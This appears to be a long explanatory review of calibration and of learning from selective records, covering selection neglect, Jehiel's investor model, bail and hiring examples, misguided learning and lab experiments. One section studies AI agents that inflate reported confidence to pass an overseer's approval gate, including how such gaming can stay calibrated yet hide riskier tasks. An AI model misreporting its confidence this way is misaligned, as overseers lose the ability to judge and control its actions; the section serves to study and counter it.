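Brom and Weigang found differences of this kind in Laya's answers to Portuguese requests. They grouped the answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. After recalibration, the gap was 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times. Small groups inflate this measure, so part of the difference is noise.

Raising the cut-off doesn't necessarily help the group with the worst results. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that as a system accepts fewer cases, its average accuracy can rise while its accuracy on the worst group falls, especially when the system relies on a misleading clue. For example, an agent might assume that tasks with short descriptions are easy. If tasks in the old language have short descriptions and hidden difficulties, the agent's forecasts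 for them will be among its most confident, and a higher cut-off will make it decline other tasks first.

An agent can look for such groups in its log. Rabanser and Papernot describe a test in which a second model predicts the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, some available information is going unused. The agent can then set a separate cut-off for each group. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with Jev comparing pairs of answers and passing the uncertain ones to GPT-6. With a single cut-off based on observed accuracy, the system lost more than two points of accuracy in 40% to 50% of trials. A more cautious rule, fitted on 96 labelled pairs, reduced that share to about 5%, and separate cut-offs for the two sources of pairs reduced it to 0.6%.

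This works only for groups that appear in the log. Brom and Weigang set Jev's cut-off on English requests, aiming for 95% accuracy, and then applied it to requests from 51 other locales. It met the target in only eight.

### Permission based on stated confidence

So far, the agent has had no reason to misstate its forecast. That changes when someone else uses the forecast to decide whether the agent may act. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an overseer who approves an action only if the agent reports a chance of success of at least g. The agent loses w(r − p)² for reporting r when the true chance is p, and gets a benefit b from approval. When p is below g, it does better by reporting exactly g than by reporting the truth if

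b > w(g − p)².

With g = 0.8 and w = 1, the penalty for claiming 80% is 0.09 when a task's true chance is 50%, but only 0.0025 when it is 75%. So even a small reward for approval makes it worthwhile to exaggerate about tasks just below the gate.

An agent faces a trilemma if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below g. It can't always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and act without being stopped, because an honest report of a chance below g fails the test. In those cases, the agent has to accept the refusal, exaggerate its chance of success, or choose a safer and less useful action.

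An overseer who knows the incentives can allow for exaggeration by raising the gate from g to g + √(b/w). If b = 0.01 and w = 1, a gate of 0.9 lets through exactly the tasks with a true chance of at least 0.8, because the agent gains by claiming at least 0.9 for those tasks but not for weaker ones. The approvals are then correct even though the agent exaggerates for tasks with a true chance between 0.8 and 0.9. This works only if approval is worth the same for every task and the higher gate is no more than 1.

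An agent can get around the gate and still pass a calibration check. Suppose the gate is 0.6, and half the agent's tasks have a true chance of success of 0.58 while the other half have 0.70. Honest reports would get only the second half approved. If the agent reports 0.64 for every task, all of them are approved and 64% succeed. The reports are calibrated in the usual sense, but the overseer can no longer use them to see which tasks are riskier. Lovén and colleagues therefore require each report to match that task's true chance of success.

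They tested the effect of a gate by choosing among answers from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. For each of 100 questions and programming tasks, they generated up to 32 answers and calculated the model's confidence in each one from the probabilities it gave to the words. They kept the answer with the highest score. The score penalised the squared gap between confidence and correctness, and could include a bonus for confidence at or above the gate.

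Without the bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the average squared gap compared with taking a single answer. With a large bonus, the gap was 41% higher than without one. On tasks where the model's usual accuracy was below a gate of 0.7, 66% of the answers chosen with a bonus had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. The main results held for two other models, and the shift towards the gate disappeared when the researchers chose answers at random.

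The bonus was part of the formula for choosing answers, so the experiment shows that selecting for approval favours overconfident answers, but not that a model learns to exaggerate when its training rewards approval. The researchers originally asked the model to state its confidence, but 93% of the answers selected in that version claimed certainty, which left almost no variation to study.

The theory also assumes that the overseer eventually scores every report, including those for refused actions. In the attempt loop, a refused task has no outcome, so its report can't be scored. The overseer can catch an agent that claims 80% and succeeds half the time, because it allows those tasks and sees the failures. But if an agent reports 50% for tasks it would complete 80% of the time, the tasks are refused, and neither the agent nor the overseer finds out that the report was too low.

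## Learning from records that leave out declined tasks

Success rates estimated from a log of attempts can be wrong however long the log gets, if whoever chose the tasks used information that the learner doesn't take into account. Suppose an experienced programmer tries to fix only the bugs in code that looks manageable. A newcomer who reads the log can see each bug report and whether the fix worked, but not what the programmer thought of the code. If 80% of the attempted bugs with short reports got fixed, that rate is right for short reports that an expert has picked out, but probably too high for short reports in general.

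Let x be what the learner knows about a task, y its outcome, and q the probability that the chooser attempts it, given everything the chooser knows. The success rate in the log is then

E[y | x, attempted] = E[y | x] + Cov(y, q | x) / E[q | x].

The last term is the error, and more data doesn't reduce it. It is zero if, among tasks that look the same to the learner, the chooser was as likely to attempt those that would fail as those that would succeed. An agent that chose by its own forecasts and grouped its log by those forecasts meets this condition, which is why it could recalibrate from its own log. The error is positive if the chooser could recognize tasks likely to succeed that the learner can't. It can also be negative, for example if a senior programmer takes only the bugs that nobody else could fix, so the log makes bug fixing look harder than it is.

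Selection neglect means treating the outcomes of chosen cases as if they represented all cases. *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) cites a 2009 study in which Koehler and Mercer applied the term to mutual fund investors. Fund companies advertise only their best performers, and neither novice nor expert investors allowed for this.

### Jehiel's investors

Jehiel's *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (2018) models a setting where everyone learns from a record like this and also adds to it. In his example, half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. Before deciding whether to open a business, an investor gets a signal about it. The signal is equally likely to be Good or Medium for a lucrative business, and equally likely to be Bad or Medium for a poor one.

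Investors don't know these probabilities, but they can study every business that somebody has opened. They see how each one turned out and form their own impression of it, so two investors may get different signals from the same lucrative business. Ideas that nobody acted on leave no record. An investor whose own idea looks Medium therefore finds all the past businesses that also look Medium and uses their success rate as a forecast.

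The table shows what this investor would find if earlier investors had considered 800 ideas, 400 of them lucrative.

| Businesses that look Medium to the new investor | Lucrative | Poor | Share lucrative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ideas, opened or not | 200 | 200 | 1/2 |
| On record, if earlier investors opened on Good or Medium | 200 | 100 | 2/3 |
| On record, if earlier investors opened only on Good | 100 | 0 | 1 |

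In the middle row, earlier investors opened all 400 lucrative businesses, because these always look Good or Medium. They opened only 200 of the poor ones, because the rest looked Bad. The new investor gets a fresh Medium signal from half of each group, which is 200 lucrative businesses and 100 poor ones. In the last row, earlier investors opened only the 200 lucrative businesses that looked Good to them, and no poor ones. Half of those 200 look Medium to the new investor, and all 100 did well.

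Suppose opening a business costs 60, and it returns 100 if it is lucrative and nothing if it is poor. The break-even chance of success is 0.6, so nobody should open a business on a Medium signal, which loses 10 on average. But if everyone opens on Good or Medium, investors who learn from the record will estimate the chance of success on a Medium signal at 2/3 and expect a gain of about 7. They therefore keep opening Medium businesses, which keeps the record misleading. Their average forecast for the businesses they open is 0.78, but only 0.67 of these businesses succeed, and this overconfidence of 0.11 persists. Checking the forecasts against the record doesn't reveal it, because two-thirds of the recorded businesses that look Medium did succeed.

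The error disappears if the learner gets the same signal from an old business that its owner acted on. The businesses on record that look Medium are then the ones that somebody opened on a Medium signal, and half of them are lucrative. So optimism in this model requires both that declined projects are left out and that the learner sees projects differently from the people who chose them. Jehiel proves that in that case investors never invest too little, provided that higher signals are more typical of higher returns. Without that proviso, investors can open too few businesses, as they do in one of his examples.

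### Why skilled predecessors make it worse

A naive investor does worst when learning from people who choose well. Poor businesses that look Medium are the only warning in the record, and skilled investors keep them out of it. Suppose a share λ of earlier investors knew the true probabilities and opened only on Good, while the rest opened on Good or Medium. The record then puts the chance of success after a Medium signal at

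(2 − λ) / (3 − 2λ).

This is 2/3 when no investors are skilled, 3/4 when half are, and 1 when all are. If earlier investors had opened businesses at random, the record would give the correct figure of 1/2.

Jehiel shows that, in general, the naive investors' bias increases with the share of skilled investors. Adding skilled investors can even reduce the average earnings of the whole population, if the harm to those who learn from them is large enough. He also suggests that this could explain Lerner and Malmendier's finding that business students with more classmates who had already run a business were less likely to start one themselves. If those classmates had gone into business more or less at random, their stories would have included more of the failures. This is only one possible reading, since the experienced classmates might also have given good advice.

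The naive investors' mistakes partly correct the record by adding failures to it. If the break-even chance is 0.75, they can't keep opening every Medium business, because the recorded success rate would then be only 2/3. In the steady state they open half of the Medium businesses, which brings the recorded rate to exactly 0.75. But if each generation learns only from the one before, investors may never reach that steady state. A cautious generation opens only Good businesses and leaves a perfect record, so the next generation opens every Medium one too. The resulting failures make the following generation cautious again. Jehiel describes similar cycles in a model of people deciding whether to become entrepreneurs.

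### Old tasks and fresh forecasts

An agent can make the investors' mistake with its own log. Suppose it has attempted only tasks that looked Good, and has stored the signal it acted on each time. It can correctly learn from this log that Good tasks succeed, but it can learn nothing about Medium tasks. If the agent didn't store its original signals, or no longer trusts them, it may reassess the old tasks. This could happen when a new version of a model takes over its predecessor's log, or when a model's forecasts for the same task vary. Suppose half of the old tasks now look Medium. Since all of them succeeded, the agent concludes that Medium tasks are safe, although every task it attempted looked Good when it chose it.

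After reassessment, the log has a misleading number where it previously had none. The agent can avoid this by keeping the forecast it used for each decision and grouping tasks by both the old and new forecasts. The log then correctly shows that tasks succeed when they look Good at first and Medium later, and that the agent has no evidence about tasks that look Medium both times.

Logs from other agents or people cause the same problem if the choosers knew something that the log leaves out. The agent's own failures can help it notice the problem, as long as it records them separately. In the example with a break-even chance of 0.6, an agent that attempts Medium tasks will soon notice that only half of them succeed. Jehiel's investors don't notice because they never group their own results by the signals they acted on.

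An agent that adds its own results to an inherited log learns more slowly. If it inherits 100 Medium tasks with a success rate of 2/3, it needs about 67 attempts of its own before the combined rate falls to 0.6. If it inherits 10,000, it needs about 6,700 attempts, each losing 10 on average. The larger log only delays the correction, although more records would normally make forecasts more reliable.

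### A poor judge with a good record

Selective records can also make people too confident in their ability to choose. Einhorn and Hogarth published a model of this in 1978, prompted by evidence that clinicians and other experts trusted their own judgment although it often predicted little or nothing. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) summarises the result that, under a wide range of conditions, people can learn to be overconfident in their poor judgment and stay that way. This depends on how many candidates would do well anyway (the base rate), what share of them the judge accepts (the selection ratio), and whether being accepted itself helps them succeed.

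Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, 700 of whom would do well. It hires 100 of them, believing it can recognise talent, but its choices are no better than random.

| | Would do well | Would do badly | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hired | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Rejected | 630 | 270 | 900 |

The employer sees only the top row, where 70% of the hires do well. To find out whether its judgment adds anything, it would have to compare that rate with the success rate in the bottom row, which is also 70%. It has turned down 630 people who would have done well, but none of them appears in its records.

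Now suppose the employer trains the people it hires, and as a result a third of those who would have done badly do well instead. Its success rate rises to 80%. The employer may credit its interviews with the improvement, although the training would have helped rejected applicants just as much.

A low selection ratio makes a judge with a little skill look more skilled. Suppose an employer's ratings correlate at only 0.2 with how well people would perform, and both are normally distributed. If the employer hires the top half of applicants, 76% will do well, and if it hires only the top tenth, 81% will. That is almost the same success rate as the employer who draws lots and trains its staff.

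This is a different error from the one Jehiel's investors make. If the employer forecasts that 80% of its hires will do well, it is calibrated on its attempted set, but it overrates its ability to tell which applicants will do well. The mistake shows up when conditions change. If the employer started recruiting from a group in which only 30% would do well, its success rate would fall to 53%, even with the training. It would see the failures and could correct its forecast, but it might well conclude that the applicants had got worse and that its judgment was as good as ever.

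Einhorn and Hogarth point out that people may prefer not to find out whether their judgment is good. They describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. If good service brings good tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can read customers. He could test himself by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, the test will cost him money.

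### Bail and lending

In bail and lending, the selective labels problem combines missing outcomes with unrecorded information. A judge sees a defendant in court, and a loan officer may talk to an applicant, but a program trained on the records has only what somebody wrote down.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. Half of them have relatives in court who promise to supervise them. If released before trial, 20% of this group would reoffend, compared with 60% of the others. The judge releases only the defendants with relatives in court, and nobody records whose relatives came. A program trained on the outcomes predicts that 20% of defendants with this file will reoffend, but the true rate is 40%. If the program replaced the judge and released all 1,000, 400 would reoffend instead of the 200 it predicted.

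The 20% figure correctly predicts how released defendants will behave as long as the judge keeps deciding as before. It fails only when somebody applies it to defendants the judge would have detained.

Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a bank that lent according to a recorded score, so an analyst could see which scores had no results. When the chooser uses unrecorded information, the records may include plenty of cases of every kind but nothing to show that their success rates don't apply to the declined cases.

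### Do people allow for selection?

Barron and colleagues tested Jehiel's model on 192 people in a Berlin laboratory. In the experiment, the computer rolled three ten-sided dice for each project, and the project succeeded if they added up to at least 22. Participants saw one of the three dice before deciding whether to invest. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so it was worth investing if the chance of success was above 29%. Given a die showing s, the true chance is

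(s² − s) / 200,

which is 36% for a nine and 28% for an eight. A risk-neutral investor should therefore invest only on a nine or a ten, which is 20% of the time.

Participants knew how the dice worked, so in principle they could have figured this out. They also saw a growing record, arranged by the number on their own die, of projects that two other players had invested in, but they didn't see how their own investments had turned out. If the other players invest whenever their die shows six or more, a project with a six appears from the record to have a 30% chance of success, when the true figure is 15%. Someone who took the record at face value would end up investing on a six or higher, which is half the time.

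The researchers compared four kinds of feedback, with 48 people in each group. The table shows how often participants invested in the last five of 20 rounds.

| Projects in the record | If people calculate correctly | If they trust the record | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All projects the other players considered | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Only those they invested in, having seen other dice | 20% | 50% | 36% |
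| Only those they invested in, having seen the same die | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| As in the second row, but one player is a computer that picks only successes | 20% | 58% | 42% |

The pattern fits the model. People invested more when they saw selected records, and more still with the all-knowing computer, even though they knew its rule. When everyone had seen the same die, leaving out the declined projects made almost no difference. But the effects were much smaller than the model predicts. Selection raised investment by 8 percentage points, compared with the 30 expected of someone who trusted the record completely. Participants also invested too often when they saw every project, and Barron and colleagues suggest that some people may enjoy investing. Another group, who weren't told how the dice worked and so had to rely on the record, invested more than the group in the second row.

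A second experiment, run online with 1,000 people, separated beliefs from a taste for investing. Each person made one set of investment decisions, and in most versions of the experiment they had a selected record to consult. They also chose among lotteries with known odds, once with the true chances of success and once with the chances that the record suggested. Barron and colleagues then scored each person's investment decisions as

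(n_R − n_I) / (n_R − n_T),

where n_I is the number of die values on which the person invested, n_R the number of lotteries they took at the record's odds, and n_T the number at the true odds. A score of 1 means that someone invested as if they knew the true chances, and 0 means that they took the record at face value.

In the main version, with 202 participants, the average score was −0.09. About 80% of people were at least partly naive, and 47% invested exactly as they did at the odds in the record. Leading questions didn't help, and neither did a table showing how many projects earlier participants had invested in. A simpler game with two dice raised the average score to 0.27, still much closer to trusting the record than to calculating correctly.

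Selection neglect may not explain all of this, because people without a record also invested too often in the main version. When the researchers lowered the total needed for success from 22 to 17, people without a record came closer to the correct choices, but people with a selected record still had an average score of only 0.26.

People who learn partly from their own decisions can also neglect selection, as people studying others' projects do. Barron and colleagues describe an experiment by Esponda and Vespa (2018) in which each participant decided jointly with two computer players whether to invest in a risky project. In some cases the computers' decisions were related to whether the project was good, so the participant saw results for a selected set of projects. Participants failed to allow for this selection.

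### People who fill in the blanks

Other people make the opposite error. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues found in *Constructivist Coding* (2007) that learning from selective feedback did not impair people's performance. Participants came away from training with a reconstruction based on what they knew about the task, not just a record of the outcomes they had seen.

In Ghaffarzadegan's *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (2008), 64 people had to pick profitable companies using four numbers about each one. Half of the companies were profitable. One group learned the result for every company over 120 training rounds. The other learned it only for the companies they picked, over 240 rounds. In a later test without feedback, the first group picked 52% of companies and the second only 33%.

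People with selective feedback became more cautious. According to Elwin and colleagues, these people had assumed that each company they turned down would have made a loss. Suppose someone picks 40 of 100 companies, and 30 of those make a profit. Of the 60 rejected companies, 20 would also have made a profit, so the true rate is 50%. A person who ignores the rejected companies will estimate that 75% of companies are profitable, while a person who counts them all as failures will estimate 30%.

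Ghaffarzadegan built a simulation of how this caution could develop. The simulated learner adjusts its cut-off after each mistake it knows about. With full feedback, bad picks raise the cut-off and missed opportunities lower it. A learner that assumes all its rejections were right never notices a missed opportunity, so its cut-off only goes up. Many combinations of skill, confidence and speed of learning reproduce the 33% figure in the simulation, so the match is weak evidence for any one combination.

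The finding that performance was not impaired also needs some care, because the group with selective feedback had twice as many training rounds, which may have made up for the missing results. Half of the companies were also profitable, so a group that picks only a third of all companies must miss at least 17 profitable ones in every 100 companies.

The most important difference from the Berlin experiment is that the people picking companies learned from their own choices, which they had based on numbers they could see. Their results were therefore a fair guide to companies like the ones they picked, and they had to guess only about the rest. This resembles the Berlin group in which everyone saw the same die and selection did no harm. The Berlin participants who became too optimistic were learning from choices that other people had based on dice the participants couldn't see, so even the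 results they saw were misleading.

Counting the missing projects as failures would have helped those participants. If the other players invest on a six or higher, they invest in half of all projects. For a participant whose own die shows a six, 30% of the recorded projects succeed, and counting the missing half as failures gives 15%, which is exactly right. To do this, participants had to think about projects they had never seen. The people picking companies had looked at every company they turned down, which may have made the missing results easier to remember. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this mattered.

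People can take missing cases into account when they understand why the cases are missing. In four experiments, Hayes and Navarro (2019, *Selective sampling and inductive inference*) gave people identical sets of examples but different rules for which examples had been left out. People's conclusions depended on the rule.

The number of cases people accept also affects what they learn. *Living and Learning* (2012) reports two recruitment experiments in which participants whose goal was to perform well hired few applicants and kept their initial wrong beliefs. They also came to think that suitable applicants were rare. Participants whose goal was to learn hired more people and corrected their beliefs.

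## When failures are blamed on something else

An agent can see all its failures and still think highly of its ability if something else could explain them. Suppose a project succeeds 90% of the time when the manager and the employee are both skilled, and 10% of the time otherwise. The manager is 90% sure of being skilled and 50% sure that the employee is, and then sees the project fail. By Bayes' rule, the manager's confidence should fall only to 83% for their own skill, but to 17% for the employee's. A manager who started out 50% sure of each person's skill would lower both figures to 36%.

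The self-serving attribution bias is the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, show that it can arise without self-deception in people who start out overconfident and reason correctly from there. What gets blamed depends on how the causes combine. If either a manager's or an employee's skill is enough for success, an overconfident manager attributes failure to bad luck and blames the employee less than a modest manager would.

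### Acting on the wrong explanation

Misplaced blame does more harm when the agent acts on it. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that is certain its ability is higher than it really is. The agent doesn't know the quality of its environment, and chooses whatever action suits the environment it believes it is in. In one version of the model, output is

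a + φ − L(e − φ) + noise,

where a is ability, φ is the quality of the environment, e is the action, and L is the loss from an action that doesn't match the environment. The agent sees its output but not the loss.

Suppose a manager and an employee both have an ability of 20, but the manager is certain that their own is 23. The manager decides how much freedom to give the employee. Output is the sum of their abilities, minus half a point for each point of difference between the employee's freedom and ability. At first, the manager correctly believes that the employee's ability is 20, so they set freedom at 20 and expect an output of 43. They get 40. Still certain of their own ability, the manager concludes that the employee's ability is 18, because 23 + 18 − ½ × 2 = 40. The manager therefore cuts the employee's freedom to 18, which lowers output to 39.

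| Round | Freedom given | Output expected | Average output | Employee's ability, as the manager now sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 43 | 40 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 41 | 39 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 39.7 | 38.3 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 15.2 |
| In the end | 14 | 37 | 37 | 14 |

In the table, the manager sticks with each choice until the noise averages out, then explains only the latest average. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, for smooth loss functions, a Bayesian who revises the action every period and uses the whole record also ends up at the point where expected and actual output agree.

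If the manager had kept the employee's freedom at 20, their estimate of the employee would have stopped at 18 and output would have stayed at 40. Acting on the estimate triples the error and lowers output by 3 points per round. The damage is worse when mismatch matters more. If each point of mismatch lowers output by 0.75 instead of 0.5, the manager ends up rating the employee at 8, and output falls to 31.

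By the end, the manager's forecasts for this job are accurate, so they show no overconfidence on the tasks attempted. The inflated belief about ability shows only when something changes. For example, if the manager gets a new employee and assumes that employee's ability is 20, the manager will again forecast 43 and get 40.

The manager might also give up a good job. Suppose another task reliably pays 39. A realistic manager would stay and earn 40, but the overconfident one leaves after the third round, when their forecast falls below 39. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that overconfident people may jump from one task that depends on ability to the next, but found no direct evidence of this.

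### When learning limits the damage

An underconfident manager does much better. Suppose the manager is certain that their own ability is 17. They expect 37, get 40, and conclude that the employee's ability must be 26. They raise the employee's freedom to 26 and now expect 43, but the mismatch reduces output to 37. They then lower their estimate of the employee's ability to 22, where forecast and output are both 39. The manager loses only 1 point per round.

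In general, let Δ be the error in the manager's belief about their own ability, and let λ, which is between 0 and 1, be the cost of each point of mismatch. The final error about the employee is

Δ / (1 − λ) for an overconfident manager, and Δ / (1 + λ) for an underconfident one.

A badly chosen action lowers output whether the manager is overconfident or underconfident. The overconfident manager takes the low output as further proof that the employee is weak, while the underconfident manager, who has rated the employee too highly, gets evidence that the rating should be lower.

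Overconfidence doesn't always set off this spiral. Heidhues and colleagues show that it does when higher ability and a better environment change the best action in opposite directions, or when the best action depends much less on ability than on the environment. Delegation is an example of the first case, since a manager should delegate more if the employee is more able but less if the manager is more able.

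The mistake is harmless when output depends only on the action and some combined measure of ability and environment. Suppose the manager chooses how hard to work, and the right effort depends on the team's total ability. A manager who believes the abilities are 23 and 17 has the right total, 40, and so chooses the right effort. The manager can't learn from results how the total divides between the two people, but doesn't need to know that here.

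The model assumes that no evidence can change the agent's belief about its ability. Economists call such a model misspecified, because the truth isn't among the possibilities the agent considers. Heidhues and colleagues also show how the belief could arise from experience. Suppose the manager sees the team's output and a measure of how much more the manager contributed than the employee. The average of these two numbers is the manager's own ability. If the manager overestimates the difference in contributions by 6 points, they will come to overestimate their ability by 3. People seem to exaggerate their contributions. In a 1979 study that the paper cites, husbands and wives each estimated their own share of the household chores, and the two estimates typically added up to more than 100%.

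### A laboratory test

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the model on 171 men in Bonn, mostly students. The participants took an IQ test, and a week later they made choices that revealed how highly they thought they had ranked. They then had four chances to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. Each guess earned a payoff that rose with

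28.6A + Φ − 0.48|e − Φ|,

where A is the participant's true rank, from 0 to 1, Φ is the hidden number and e is the guess. The feedback was this payoff plus a little noise. Printed tables helped participants work out which number would explain it, given the rank they believed they had. People who overrated their rank would find the payoff disappointing, and could blame the hidden number for being low.

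Each participant played six rounds, each with a new number. In half the rounds, the feedback reflected every new guess, while in the other half it reflected only the first guess, and participants knew this. The table shows how the average gap between guess and number had changed since the first guess. A negative figure means guesses had become too low.

| Guess | Overconfident, feedback on every guess | Overconfident, feedback on the first guess only | Underconfident, feedback on every guess |
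| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | −3.7 | −3.4 | +2.8 |
| Third | −4.2 | −3.0 | +1.3 |
| Fourth | −4.5 | −3.0 | +1.3 |

The 79 overconfident participants drifted further from the truth only when their own guesses affected the feedback, as the model predicts. The 79 underconfident participants overshot and then partly corrected themselves. The 13 who had judged their rank correctly stayed close to the right number.

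Most of the overconfident group's error came from their first inference, before they could mislead themselves by acting on it. Between the second and fourth guesses, informative feedback lowered their guesses by a further 1.2 points compared with the rounds without it. The error was also about 40% smaller than the model predicted. Götte and Kozakiewicz attribute this to people revising their beliefs about their rank, which the model doesn't allow. The overconfident group overestimated their rank by 29 percentiles before the task and by 17 afterwards, and 18% ended up estimating it correctly.

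Pride explains part of the result. Another 155 men did the same task with payoffs based on someone else's IQ rank. Those who overrated that person also tended to blame the hidden number, but their final guesses were on average 1.1 points closer to it than those of men who overrated themselves. Of this group, 27% ended up with the right rank. People can therefore blame the wrong cause even when their self-image isn't at stake, but they seem more likely to persist when it is.

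### Moving to a new environment

Hestermann and Le Yaouanq reach a more hopeful conclusion about overconfidence because their agents are unsure of their ability and can change their minds about it. Suppose half of all environments are favourable and success rates are as follows.

| | Favourable environment | Unfavourable environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled agent | 80% | 50% |
| Unskilled agent | 50% | 20% |

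An unskilled agent in a favourable environment succeeds half the time, as a skilled agent would in an unfavourable one. If the agent is 80% sure of being skilled, a long record of 50% success won't change its confidence. The agent learns to forecast its success rate correctly in that environment, but can't tell whether that rate is due to its ability or its environment.

An agent that is free to move will correct this mistake. It leaves because it expects to succeed 59% of the time in a new environment, although its true average elsewhere is 35%. If the new environment is unfavourable, its success rate falls to 20%, a rate only an unskilled agent could have. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that such an agent eventually settles in a favourable environment. It may still overrate its ability a little, but not enough to leave.

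An underconfident agent can instead get trapped in an unfavourable environment. Suppose a skilled agent starts in one and is only 20% sure that it is skilled. It succeeds 50% of the time there and expects to succeed only 41% of the time elsewhere, so it stays, even though its true average elsewhere is 65%. Its pessimism keeps it from getting the evidence that would correct that pessimism, as in the hot stove effect.

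Heidhues and colleagues suggest that switching tasks can protect overconfidence, because each new task brings new circumstances to learn about and blame. Their conclusion differs from that of Hestermann and Le Yaouanq mainly because the two papers make different assumptions about whether the agent can doubt its ability. Even in Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model, an unskilled agent that was certain it was skilled would keep changing environments forever. The agents in that model also know how common favourable environments are. An agent that didn't know this might respond to repeated failure by concluding that most environments are bad.

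### Comparing rival explanations

Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, asks which mistaken beliefs can last when agents are willing to replace them. The agent acts on one theory and switches to a rival if the rival fits the record better by a large enough factor. A theory can survive if the agent has some chance of keeping it forever when the agent starts with beliefs close to the ones the theory leads to. In a version of the manager's problem, any degree of overconfidence can survive, even when the rival is the truth. Mild underconfidence can also survive, but stronger underconfidence can do so only at some levels.

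The difference arises because the agent has a limited set of actions. Suppose the underconfident manager can give the employee a freedom of either 20 or 25. At 20, the manager infers from the output that the employee's ability is 26 and switches to 25. At 25, the manager infers an ability of 22 and switches back. The manager therefore sees results from both actions, and no single figure for the employee's ability explains them all assuming the manager's ability is 17. A theory that puts the manager's ability closer to the truth fits the results better.

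An overconfident manager choosing between 20 and 17 settles at 17 instead of going back and forth. At 20, output suggests that the employee's ability is 18, so the manager moves to 17. Output there suggests 16, so the manager stays. The results from 17 fit the manager's theory perfectly. If the underconfident manager could choose 22, they would settle there and could stay mistaken too.

Separate evidence about ability can undermine overconfidence, but only if the agent considers the right alternatives. Ba describes a worker who believes their ability is 2 when it is really 1, and whose teammate has an ability of 3. The worker's performance reviews average 1, when someone with an ability of 2 would expect 4. If the worker will consider any pair of abilities, they eventually discover the mistake from the reviews. But they may never change their mind if they consider only small changes to their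 current theory, and only theories in which they are at least as able as the teammate. A lower opinion of themselves would fit the reviews better, but they would also have to lower their opinion of the teammate, which would make the team's output harder to explain.

Ba also considers investors who misjudge the market as a whole but can learn about individual assets. A very pessimistic investor buys only the safe asset, so never sees evidence that would correct the pessimism. A mildly optimistic investor can blame disappointing returns on the particular assets they bought, but a very optimistic one can't, because even the worst asset they think possible would return more than they see.

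### Luck and memory

Agents can also become overconfident on average because they attribute bad results to luck. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, studies Bayesian agents whose reward is effort times ability, plus noise. Agents who think they are more able try harder, and their effort affects how much they learn from the result.

Suppose two agents both have an ability of 10, but luck has left one believing 12 and the other 8. Each belief has a variance of 1, and each agent's effort equals its estimate of its ability. If the noise in their results has a variance of 100 however hard they try, the overconfident agent gets clearer evidence about its ability because it works harder. After one more result, its estimate is 10.8 on average, and the other agent's is 8.8. The overconfident agent has corrected more of its error, so the two are underconfident by 0.2 on average.

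The opposite happens if trying harder makes results much more erratic. Suppose the variance of the noise is e⁴/100, where e is effort. The overconfident agent then has good reason to attribute a disappointing result to chance. After the next result, the estimates average 11.2 and 9.2, an overconfidence of 0.2. In general, Lemoine finds average overconfidence when a 1% increase in effort raises the variance of the noise by more than about 2%. The bias disappears only as the amount of evidence approaches infinity.

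This result also depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Lemoine assumes that each agent's initial estimate is close to its true ability. If the agents instead start by assuming they are typical of a population whose range of abilities they know, their beliefs stay right on average.

An agent can avoid blaming anything for its failures if it forgets them. Götte and Kozakiewicz cite a 2020 study by Zimmermann among the evidence that people protect their self-image through selective recall. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of its tasks and remembers every success but only half of its failures. Its remembered success rate is

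0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%.

At stakes of +1 and −1, the agent would keep attempting these tasks and losing money on them. More attempts wouldn't help if it kept forgetting failures at the same rate. The error arises only if the agent forgets failures more often than successes and doesn't correct for this. A complete written log would fix the error, but varied tasks or a willingness to consider other theories would not.

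### A mistake that breeds pessimism

A wrong model of the world can also make agents too pessimistic. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) studies managers who commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that bad luck makes good luck more likely next time. Each manager interviews one candidate and sees a second only after turning down the first. Managers learn about the pool of candidates from earlier managers' records.

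Suppose candidates' scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and managers hire the first candidate if the score is above 100. The candidates they turn down average 92. If managers expect the next candidates to beat the average by half of this shortfall, they expect them to average 104. Those candidates actually average 100, so the managers conclude that they came from a pool that averages only 96.

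In symbols, if managers hire anyone who scores above c, their estimate of the late pool's average is

μ₂ − γ(μ₁ − E[X₁ | X₁ ≤ c]),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true averages of the early and late pools, X₁ is the first candidate's score, and γ is the share of a shortfall that managers expect to reverse. A lower estimate makes managers less choosy. They then see second candidates only after even weaker first ones, expect a bigger rebound, and are more disappointed when it doesn't happen. If managers can't go back to a candidate they have turned down, they end up believing that the late pool averages about 95 and hiring anyone who scores above about 97. The best cut-off is 100.

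This error requires both the fallacy and the missing interviews. Managers without the fallacy would estimate the average correctly from the same records. Managers with the fallacy would also get it right if they always saw both candidates, because their disappointments after weak candidates would balance their pleasant surprises after strong ones. The overconfident manager never doubts their own ability, so they blame the employee. Similarly, managers in the hiring example never doubt the rebound they expect, so they blame the candidate pool.

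### Separating ability from circumstances

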